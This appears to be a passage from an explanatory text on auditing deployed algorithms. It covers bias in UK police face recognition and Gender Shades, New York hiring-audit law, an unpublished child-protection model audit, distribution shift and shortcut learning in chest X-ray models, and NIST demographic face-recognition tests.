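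Even with a careful report, outsiders can be unable to work out a system's error rates in use if the deployer withholds a fact. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) named the exact version of the Cognitec program and published error rates at several thresholds. But the Home Office and the police have refused to say which threshold they use, and the false positive rate for Black women ranged from zero to 72% depending on the threshold.

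### The face products, tested again

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini examined whether publicly naming companies had led them to improve. In August 2018, six months after the Gender Shades results came out, they ran the same parliamentary portraits through the three products named in that audit. They also tested two new products, Amazon's Rekognition and one from Kairos, a smaller American company. Buolamwini had led the first audit, so this was not an independent replication.

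The table shows the share of each group that each product assigned to the wrong gender.

| Product | Named in the first audit | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
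| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions by the time of the re-test. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 30.4 percentage points for Face++, 19.3 for Microsoft and 17.7 for IBM. Of the 271 darker-skinned women in the test set, Microsoft's product misclassified about 56 in 2017 and about four in the re-test, while IBM's new version still misclassified 46. IBM had tested its new version on a different set of photographs and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, a fifth of the rate in the re-test.

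Amazon's product misclassified 85 of the same women and Kairos's 61, which is roughly where the named products had been a year earlier.

We would expect that pattern if publicity caused the improvement, but the study's design cannot establish that it did, mainly because nobody tested the two unnamed products in 2017. Rekognition may have misclassified 49% of darker-skinned women that year, in which case it improved as much as IBM's product without being named, or it may have misclassified 31%, as it did in 2018, and not improved at all.

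The named companies may also have been different to begin with. IBM and Microsoft, by their own account, were already working on improvements when they received the first results. All three companies were also told privately before the results were made public. Raji and Buolamwini say this procedure comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the vendor first and allow time for a repair. The private notice alone might have led to some of the improvement, although a company that knows publication is coming has more reason to hurry.

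The re-test used the same portraits as the first audit, so a company could also have improved on official portraits, or on these particular politicians, without doing as well on everyday pictures. The re-test shows that the products had changed and that companies could close large gaps within months, but it gives weaker evidence about why this happened.

Amazon disputed the result. Matt Wood, then a senior AI executive at Amazon Web Services, said that the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition, and that people could infer little about facial recognition, the use that worried them, from a test of gender classification. Amazon said it had tested the current version on more than 12,000 images and found no significant difference in accuracy among six ethnic groups.

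Buolamwini replied that a company with one face product shown to be biased should not expect its other face products to be unbiased. Dozens of AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, defended the study in an open letter.

Amazon was right that a gender-classification error rate is not a false-match rate, so quoting the 31.4% as one would be wrong. The other two objections are weaker. The August version was the one customers were using that month, though a newer version may well have been better. Amazon's own test compared averages for ethnic groups, which can hide a failure concentrated among the women in a group, and that was the failure at issue. Amazon did not release the images, so outsiders could not check the test.

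### A known bias in the police database

The Home Office received the NPL's draft findings on the Cognitec program in March 2024. Ministers first heard of the bias that October, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The final report followed in April 2025 and became public in December 2025. At the Home Office's figure of about 25,000 searches a month, police forces ran around half a million searches in the 21 months between the draft findings and the report's release.

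*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the technology was biased, and the council ordered a higher threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

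At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. The forces counted the missing 10,500 as lost leads, but the figure does not separate right matches from wrong ones. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the share of true matches found by only about seven percentage points. The police saw a far larger drop, perhaps because most of the candidates that disappeared were the wrong people. Or perhaps pictures from real crimes, which are often blurred or badly lit, score so much lower than the volunteers' photographs that the higher threshold removed many correct matches too. The police could have checked by following up a sample of the lost matches and counting how many were correct, but the documents, as Wilding and Boffey describe them, contain no such count.

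The official defence is that people check the program's matches. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that a trained user and then an investigating officer must look at every possible match, that a match is intelligence and not evidence, and that investigators always seek corroboration. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought the Idemia algorithm as a replacement. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a wrong match.

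The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, had a narrower complaint, that it had not been told sooner. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney said the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, and called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told". The delay also meant that the police inspectorate was encouraging forces to make fuller use of these facial recognition searches in early 2025, before the results were published, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported.

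The same inspectorate, HMICFRS, later examined the checks on which the official defence depends. The Home Office had asked it to look at, among other things, whether the bias had affected anyone. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises the findings from November 2026:

- Some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without carrying out enough other checks.
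- Forces did not always record their use of the searches.
- Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.
- The algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

The first of these findings weakens the defence most, because a second look protects people only if the officer is prepared to reject the match. The gaps in the records also make it hard to answer the Home Office's question. If a force did not log the search that made someone a suspect, an inspector cannot trace that person or check whether the match was wrong. The ICO had found similar weaknesses when it audited five forces earlier in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was lower for searches of stored images than for live cameras, and that forces needed to do more to check accuracy and reduce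 the risk of bias.

HMICFRS counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The rate was 56% before the threshold went up and 14% in the month when the higher threshold was in force. The two sources may count slightly differently, but it seems very unlikely that the police had gone back to the stricter setting.

In November 2026 the government announced legislation to create new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A watchdog could shorten the next delay if officials had to send it test results when they received them. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had asked for something similar after the 2025 report, saying that oversight depends on the timely publication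 of research.

### New York's hiring audits

British officials could choose when to publish, but New York City tried to remove that choice for employers that use hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants that the tool is in use.

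The summary reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the ratio is

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool passes 40% of White men, the group with the highest rate, and 30% of Asian women, the ratio for Asian women is 0.75. Many tools give a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the sample median. The law sets no pass mark, though many readers apply the American rule of thumb of 0.80, and it does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio.

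The median is a convenient cutoff, but few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The rates are 52% and 48%, a ratio of 0.92. The employer then interviews the 50 highest scorers, of whom 40 are men and 10 are women. The interview rates are 8% and 2%, a ratio of 0.25. The published ratio of 0.92 would be correct, but a woman applying for the job could learn almost nothing from it about her chances.

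The ratio leaves out other things as well:

- It does not measure whether the tool picks good employees, or whether it makes more mistakes about one group than another.
- The required categories do not include age or disability.
- An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.
- The data may come from other employers who use the same tool, so the ratio need not describe the employer who posts it.

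Galdón-Clavell adds that the law covers the tool but not the human decisions before and after it, which in Barcelona included choosing the search terms and the shortlist.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked whether 391 employers had posted the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13.

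The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no posted audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance". They therefore do not conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law, although Galdón-Clavell's summary of the study refers to the 391 as "covered employers".

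The same discretion affects the audits that do appear. Galdón-Clavell, citing the study, reports that 96% of published audits had passing impact ratios. Most hiring tools in use across the city may treat groups similarly, but this figure is weak evidence of that because it covers only employers who chose to publish. An employer who receives a poor ratio can drop the tool or decide that the law never applied to it, and has good reason to do one or the other, since a rejected applicant could cite the ratio in a discrimination claim.

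A regulator could settle some of this by asking employers what they use. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department also relied on public complaints, but when the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached the right department.

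The 17 cases are only potential ones, for the reason Wright and colleagues give. Still, two sets of officials looked at the same companies and reached very different counts, which suggests that the department had not checked very carefully. Complaints are a poor substitute for such checks, because an applicant who never received a notice has no way of knowing there was a tool to complain about.

### An audit that nobody released

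Employers in New York have a legal duty to publish something, but no such duty applied to the audit described in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026). In 2019 and 2020 Eticas, the organisation behind the Barcelona audit, examined a model that a Latin American government uses to identify children who may need protection. The international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit, and the ministry responsible for family policy received it. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but neither the funder nor the ministry has published it. The 2026 paper gives the findings for the first time, without naming the funder, the ministry or the country.

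The model uses 280 variables from seven government sources, in a dataset of 3.9 million children. Each month it produces lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas that flag children whose estimated risk is in the top 5%.

Officials described the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicted a narrower label, entry into a programme that separates a child from the family. Of five candidate labels, the model could predict this one best. Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, because it has no places, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore identifies children who resemble the agency's past cases. This is the same mistake as using cost to measure illness, except that here, according to the auditors, the developers chose the label for its predictability.

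The developers reported an AUROC of 0.94. At the threshold that triggers alerts, the model found 73% of the children who were later separated from their families. About three children in 1,000 were separated. At these rates, 300 out of 100,000 children would be separated. The model would flag 5,000 children, including 219 of those 300, and miss the other 81. About 96% of its alerts would concern children who were never separated. That may be acceptable if an alert brings a family some help, but much less so if it brings suspicion. A caseworker who knows only the AUROC has little basis for judging whether the alerts are acceptable.

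The developers had left 16- and 17-year-olds, and children with no information about their parents, out of training and testing, so the model had no basis for the scores it gave them every month. Indigenous children received higher risk scores than others even though the developers had removed indigenous status from the inputs. Removing it had mainly made the disparity harder to monitor. Scores also rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell, which supported Eticas's earlier public warning that the model would work as a poverty detector.

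Eticas recommended, among other things, that the ministry tell caseworkers the detection rate and record indigenous status only for evaluation. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether the ministry adopted any of this and assume the system is still running.

Readers have only the auditors' word for their account. Without the country, the version of the model or the report itself, nobody else can check the figures, and a family in the affected country cannot tell that the findings concern their own children. Eticas got broad access to the data through the same confidentiality agreement that keeps these details secret. Pymetrics had opened its code to auditors under a contract that protected their right to publish, so auditors can sometimes have both access and the right to publish, but they have to secure that right before the work starts.

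A year later, the same organisation audited Robot Laura, a program that warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit and published it in full. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the program's alerts for men were correct, compared with 39.3% for women. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not report whether the hospitals acted on this result, but hospital staff can read the published audit and ask.

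Findings can also come out against an institution's wishes. In 2022, after civil-society groups brought a constitutional challenge, a court in Buenos Aires ordered technical examinations of the face-recognition system the city used to find fugitives. The examiners found that officials had also used it to search for over 15,000 people who were not listed as fugitives. The system was declared unconstitutional. Such litigation is slow and depends on someone already suspecting a problem, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard would prefer the development banks and foundations that pay for these systems to require independent evaluation as a condition of funding.

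By one count, fewer than 20 audits and assessments of systems deployed in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia have been published in the past ten years. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector of Latin America alone. The number of unpublished audits is unknown. Two of the three full audits that Eticas describes had never been released, including one of a national system for matching jobseekers with vacancies.

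## Why error rates change in a new population or setting

Many hospitals, employers and police forces that use a machine-learning system will find no published audit of it from their own country, let alone one that covers the people they deal with. They have to rely on a test done elsewhere, and its error rates can be wrong for them even if the auditor made no mistakes. An error rate depends on the software, the people it is used on, and how staff and equipment record them. Any difference in the people or the recording between the test and the place of use is a distribution shift.

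### What can change

Let X stand for the inputs a model receives, such as the pixels of a chest X-ray, and Y for the outcome it predicts, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome in a population. It factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

When a fixed model moves to a new hospital, the mix of inputs, P(X), and the chance of the outcome for a patient with given inputs, P(Y | X), can change. The base rate, P(Y), and the distribution of inputs among ill patients and among healthy ones, P(X | Y), can change too. The new hospital may also measure X or record Y differently.

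| What changes | What stays the same | Example | Visible without outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | The risk for given inputs | A hospital treats older patients | Yes |
| The base rate | What ill and healthy patients look like | An outbreak makes pneumonia more common | Only indirectly |
| The relation between X and Y | Often the mix of inputs | A new drug lowers the death rate among patients with the same test results | No |
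| How the hospital measures X | The patients | A new scanner produces darker images | Usually, though it can look like a new mix of patients |
| How the hospital records Y | The patients | Staff start counting "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia | No |

A hospital can compare this month's X-rays with last year's as soon as it has them, but outcomes may take months to arrive, and some never do. If only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the inputs and scores look the same as before, so staff get no warning that the scores are now wrong. Collecting outcomes will reveal that change. But a change in how the hospital records outcomes can look like a change in the disease or the model, so someone also has to check the outcome definitions.

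The kind of shift determines which of the old figures still hold. If only the base rate changes, the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the AUROC stay the same, but positive predictive value and calibration change. If only the mix of inputs changes, a model that gives the true risk for every input remains calibrated, but its error rates and AUROC can change, because the new patients may be easier or harder to classify.

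Settings tend to differ in several ways at once. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Mount Sinai's patients were also older, with an average age of 63, compared with 47 at NIH and 50 in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana images came from outpatients.

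The outcome labels differed too. For Mount Sinai, software processed the radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two datasets used. Part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% therefore comes from how pneumonia was recorded rather than how common it was, but Zech and colleagues could not say how much.

### What a lower base rate does to an alert

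Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the people who are ill, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it leaves 90% of healthy people unflagged. With base rate p, its positive predictive value is

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The identity behind the COMPAS dispute can also be used to calculate how the share of correct alerts changes with the prevalence of a disease. Suppose a system flags 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, and is used on 1,000 people in each of two settings. At a specialist clinic where 20% have the disease, it flags 160 of the 200 ill people and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so 67% of its alerts are correct. In a screening programme where 2% have the disease, it flags 16 of the 20 ill people and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only 14% of its alerts are correct.

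The scores also become misleading. If a score of 50% was right at the clinic, the odds of illness for someone with that score in the screening programme are multiplied by (0.02/0.98) / (0.20/0.80), or about 0.08, and the true risk is 7.5%. The programme could correct every score by multiplying its odds by the same factor if only the base rate had changed.

A drop in the base rate also lowers the share of people flagged, which staff can see without knowing who is ill. Here the share falls from 24% to 11.4%. If staff assume that the two error rates have not changed, they can calculate the new base rate as (0.114 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 2%. But this estimate can be far off if the error rates have changed even slightly. If specificity had risen to 92% in the new setting, the system would flag 9.4% of people, and the same formula would give a base rate slightly below zero.

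These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but both often change because patients with and without the disease differ between settings. A specialist clinic sees more advanced disease, which is usually easier to detect. If the system finds 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones, its sensitivity is 80% where three-quarters of the cases are severe and 60% where only a quarter are. People without the disease who attend a specialist clinic often have another condition that resembles it, so specificity might be higher in screening, say 95%. With a sensitivity of 60%, the PPV in the screening programme would be 11% if specificity stayed at 90% and 20% if it rose to 95%, so the 14% calculated with fixed sensitivity and specificity could be too high or too low.

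One of the models that Zech and colleagues trained shows both effects. They trained it on Mount Sinai's images and, for each hospital, set a threshold that caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. Between Mount Sinai and the NIH images, specificity fell from 43.2% to 17.5% and PPV from 48.2% to 1.4%. The base rate accounts for nearly all of the fall in PPV, which would still have dropped to about 2% if specificity had stayed at 43.2%. The fall in specificity is a separate problem, as it means the model raised a false alarm for 82.5% of people without pneumonia at NIH, compared with 56.8% at Mount Sinai.

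Even these figures overstate the model's performance, because choosing a threshold that catches 95% of cases requires knowing who has pneumonia. A hospital that installed the model with its original threshold could have seen both error rates change.

### A detector that recognised the hospital

A model can do well on a test by using a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the outcome in the data but is not a sign of it. Zech and colleagues looked for shortcuts by training a neural network, modelled on a published pneumonia detector called CheXNet, on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They then measured its AUROC on patients who were not in the training data. Because they had built the models themselves, this was external validation rather than an external audit. None of the models was a product in use.

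| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The models trained at one hospital did worse at the other, but the results for the model trained on both hospitals are more revealing. It scored 0.733 on NIH patients alone, 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone, and 0.931 when the researchers put the same patients into one test.

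AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one patient who has pneumonia and one who does not, in which the patient with pneumonia is ranked higher, with ties counting as half. In the combined test set, most patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most without it came from NIH. Going by the overall rates, about 73% of the pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would get all of those pairs right. It would tie on the roughly 25% of pairs in which both patients came from the same hospital, for an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule, and it scored 0.861.

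Following the same rule required telling the hospitals apart, which the network could do. A version trained to identify an image's source was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

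To test whether the network used this, they built five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Each set contained 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC on new patients from the same mix | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
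| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When a patient's hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the model performed about equally well on the internal and external tests. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model scored on the internal test, but none of that improvement appeared in the Indiana test. A developer comparing these models on internal data would have chosen the one trained on the data where the hospital was most predictive.

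The evidence that the imbalance also made the models worse in Indiana is weaker. The AUROC there fell from 0.732 to 0.641, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and each of its figures has a margin of error of roughly 0.09. The model trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three, 0.815, so training on both did no visible harm there. The internal score of 0.931 was misleading mainly because it overstated how well the model would perform elsewhere.

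Training and testing a model for a single hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, the network could separate portable images taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the difference in scanners only when they went back and looked at the images. Performance can also drop within one institution for reasons that are harder to find. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a model for recognising COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.76 on its original data and 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer.

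Some shortcuts would go undetected no matter how many hospitals tested the model. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a model may learn to look for the tube. That works wherever doctors use tubes, but the model is then useless for untreated patients who have just arrived in an emergency department. Here the new setting is an earlier point in the patient's care, and an auditor would have to test the model on untreated patients to find the failure.

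### Equal scores, different models

In the pneumonia experiment, training rewarded the shortcut because recognising the hospital improved the score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a failure that occurs even when the shortcut brings no advantage. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data.

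Suppose that in one hospital's records, every patient with pneumonia has a cloudy patch on the X-ray and a portable scanner's label in the corner, and no healthy patient has either. A model that detects the patch and a model that detects the label would both get a perfect score. A larger test set from the same hospital would not distinguish them, because they would give the same answer for every patient there. At a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone, the first model would still be perfect, but the second would flag every patient as having pneumonia.

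Chance can affect which model the developer ends up with. Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers, which are determined by a setting called the seed. D'Amour and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Google, repeatedly trained the same systems on the same data, changing only the seed. They compared the models on ordinary test data and on stress tests, which cover conditions the ordinary test leaves out.

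One set of experiments used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common network. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
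|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same error rates on ordinary images, but their error rates varied 24 times as much on pixelated images. A copy's rank on the ordinary test poorly predicted its rank on the pixelated one, so a developer cannot use the ordinary test to choose which copy to release.

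The table also shows that underspecification explains only a small part of the loss on pixelated images. Every copy of ResNet-50 did badly on them, losing about 56 points on average, while changing the seed typically moved the result by two or three points. Choosing the best of the 50 copies would have helped a little, but that copy would still have classified pixelated images poorly.

Smaller differences can still matter if they affect particular people. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using images from four types of camera. The copies' AUROCs varied more on a fifth type than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of images was unlikely to explain the increase (p = 0.007). Two copies were calibrated almost identically on the familiar cameras but clearly differently on the new one. A clinic that bought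 a new camera could therefore find that its copy of the software now overstated the risk, while another clinic's copy did not.

The researchers also trained ten copies of a system that classifies skin conditions, and compared their accuracy on each skin type. In an audit, some copies would have looked less equally accurate across skin types than others, although all ten came from the same code and data. This evidence is tentative, and the researchers call it exploratory. Of the four skin types tested, only type IV showed variation that was hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.03), and that result would not be statistically significant after a simple correction for multiple tests.

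The language experiments had a clearer result. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, a Google language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They also tested each version on sentences that mention a profession, where the grammar made the actual share of women in that profession irrelevant. For each version, the correlation between its answers and that share was between 0.26 and 0.51. The more accurate versions did not rely on gender noticeably more or less than the others.

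An audit therefore describes one trained model, not the procedure used to train it. If a developer retrains a product on the same data and reports the same overall accuracy, an earlier finding that there was or wasn't a disparity may no longer be true.

### Whether larger pretrained models help

The pneumonia network had about 7 million adjustable numbers and BERT had 340 million, both small by current standards. Many developers now start from a foundation model, which has been trained on a very large and varied collection of data, and adapt it to their own task. There is good reason to hope this helps. A model trained on images from hundreds of scanners should be less affected by a new one, and less likely to rely on patterns specific to a single hospital.

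BiT gives some early support for this. It lost about 31 points on pixelated images, where ResNet-50 lost 56, and it also lost less on all the other altered images in the table. But the seed still mattered, and the copies of BiT varied more than those of ResNet-50 on images with altered contrast (1.9 points against 0.8). BiT was also a larger network, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the extra data.

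More recent medical writing is cautious about foundation models. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that these models change where the uncertainty comes from. A model's behaviour at a clinic depends on its original training data, how the developer adapted it, and whether what it learned suits that clinic's patients. They still list weaker performance in new populations and institutions among the familiar problems of medical AI. Their paper is a narrative review, so it offers a judgement of the literature rather than a measurement. To find out whether pretrained models perform better than conventional ones in new settings, researchers would have to test both on the same patients, at hospitals that none of the models had learned from.

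It is now harder to be sure that the test data are new to the model. Zech and colleagues knew that their network had not been trained on any images from Indiana. Auditors of a foundation model often do not know what data it was trained on, and may test it on images from a hospital they believe is new to it when those images were in the training data. The result would then look like successful transfer but would partly reflect memorization. On current evidence, large pretrained models seem likely to lose less accuracy on average when conditions change, but there is little basis for assuming that a particular model will work in a particular clinic.

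### Face recognition and the population it learned from

The largest body of evidence on how performance varies between populations comes from NIST, the US government's standards institute, which tests face-recognition algorithms that developers submit. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, taken from American police, visa, immigration and border records. Many of the algorithms were prototypes.

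False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than a hundred. In good-quality photographs from immigration applications, these rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. With most algorithms, women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Rates were also higher for children and the elderly. False negative rates varied much less, usually by less than a factor of three.

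Some algorithms from Chinese developers were exceptions to the pattern. They had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. An earlier paper, *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, combined eight algorithms from Western countries into one and five from East Asian countries into another. At the strict settings needed for security, the Western combination was more accurate on white faces and the East Asian combination was more accurate on East Asian faces.

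The obvious explanation is that each developer trained on the faces that were easiest to collect at home. If so, other algorithms' high error rates on East Asian faces were not an unavoidable result of how those faces look. But developers do not usually publish their training data, so Grother and colleagues could only use a company's location as a stand-in. A Chinese company may also test its software mainly on Chinese customers and correct the errors those customers notice. Separating these explanations would require training one algorithm on different populations. Grother and colleagues did not retrain any algorithm or try to explain the causes. NIST's current page on the subject, *FRTE Demographics*, says only that such gaps "can occur" when the training images under-represent a group.

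The way pictures are taken can change which group has the highest error rate. In American police photographs, Black people had the lowest false negative rates of any race, but in pictures taken at the border, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest. Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to picture quality, since police photographers follow a standard set-up designed to work for all skin colours, while border officers have little time and poor control over the lighting. The comparison is not exact, because the police records list race and the border records list country of birth. Even so, a police force and an airport using the same algorithm could find that it misses different groups most often.

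Some people in the industry think that the large ratios exaggerate the problem. Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that only four of 116 algorithms tested on police photographs had a false match rate above 1% for any group. That is a fair point about verification, in which the software compares two pictures, for instance to unlock a phone. It is much less reassuring about searches of a database, because every person enrolled is another chance of a false match. If a search consists of N separate comparisons, each with false match rate FMR, the chance of at least one false match is

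1 − (1 − FMR)^N

Suppose two groups have false match rates of one in a million and one in 10,000, both far below 1%, and a database holds 10,000 people from each group. If false matches occur only within a group, a search for someone who is not in the database returns a false match about 1% of the time for the first group and 63% of the time for the second. NIST notes that most search algorithms work this way, but that a significant minority do not and need to be tested directly. Grother and colleagues found a few search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups, including one from Idemia, which now supplies the British police.

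The formula also means that a false positive rate changes with the database, even if the software and the people searched for stay the same. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a search algorithm that produced about 200 times as many false positives for East Asian women as for European women. The test database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 European women. On the same assumptions, and as long as the rates are low, the unequal numbers would account for a factor of about 3.4, and the algorithm itself for the remaining factor of about 60. For West African women, the same correction raises the ratio. NIST gives a ratio of 19, but the database held only 10,675 West African women, so the ratio per person enrolled is closer to 50. NIST warns that the figures do not carry over to other databases and are useful mainly for comparing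 algorithms on this one.

The same document describes an algorithm whose rates for all groups were within three times the rate for East European women, so large gaps are not inevitable. But they persisted in NIST's verification test of July 2022. Depending on the algorithm, the worst-off group's false match rate ranged from about six to more than 300 times the geometric mean for all groups, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*.

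By March 2026, more than 350 algorithms were in NIST's FRTE 1:1 test, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. In August, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* that the best of them had become hard to tell apart on the established benchmarks, and that competition was moving towards demographic performance and difficult pictures. A month later, Singal (2026) found in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the ranking had changed but the gaps between demographic groups had persisted. In a separate NIST test of software that estimates a person's age, the newest algorithms have smaller gaps, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

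Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* repeats Idemia's claim that its latest search algorithm is in the top tier for fairness in false positives. The British laboratory found thresholds at which Idemia's program made no errors for any group, but a police force with blurred pictures and a larger database than the laboratory's would have to test whether a suitable threshold still exists.

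## Hospital and clinic models tested away from where they were built

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so researchers can take a finished model to a new hospital and count its errors there. Most models are somewhat less accurate at the new hospital. The loss varies widely, and the change in patients is only one cause.

### How much accuracy models lose

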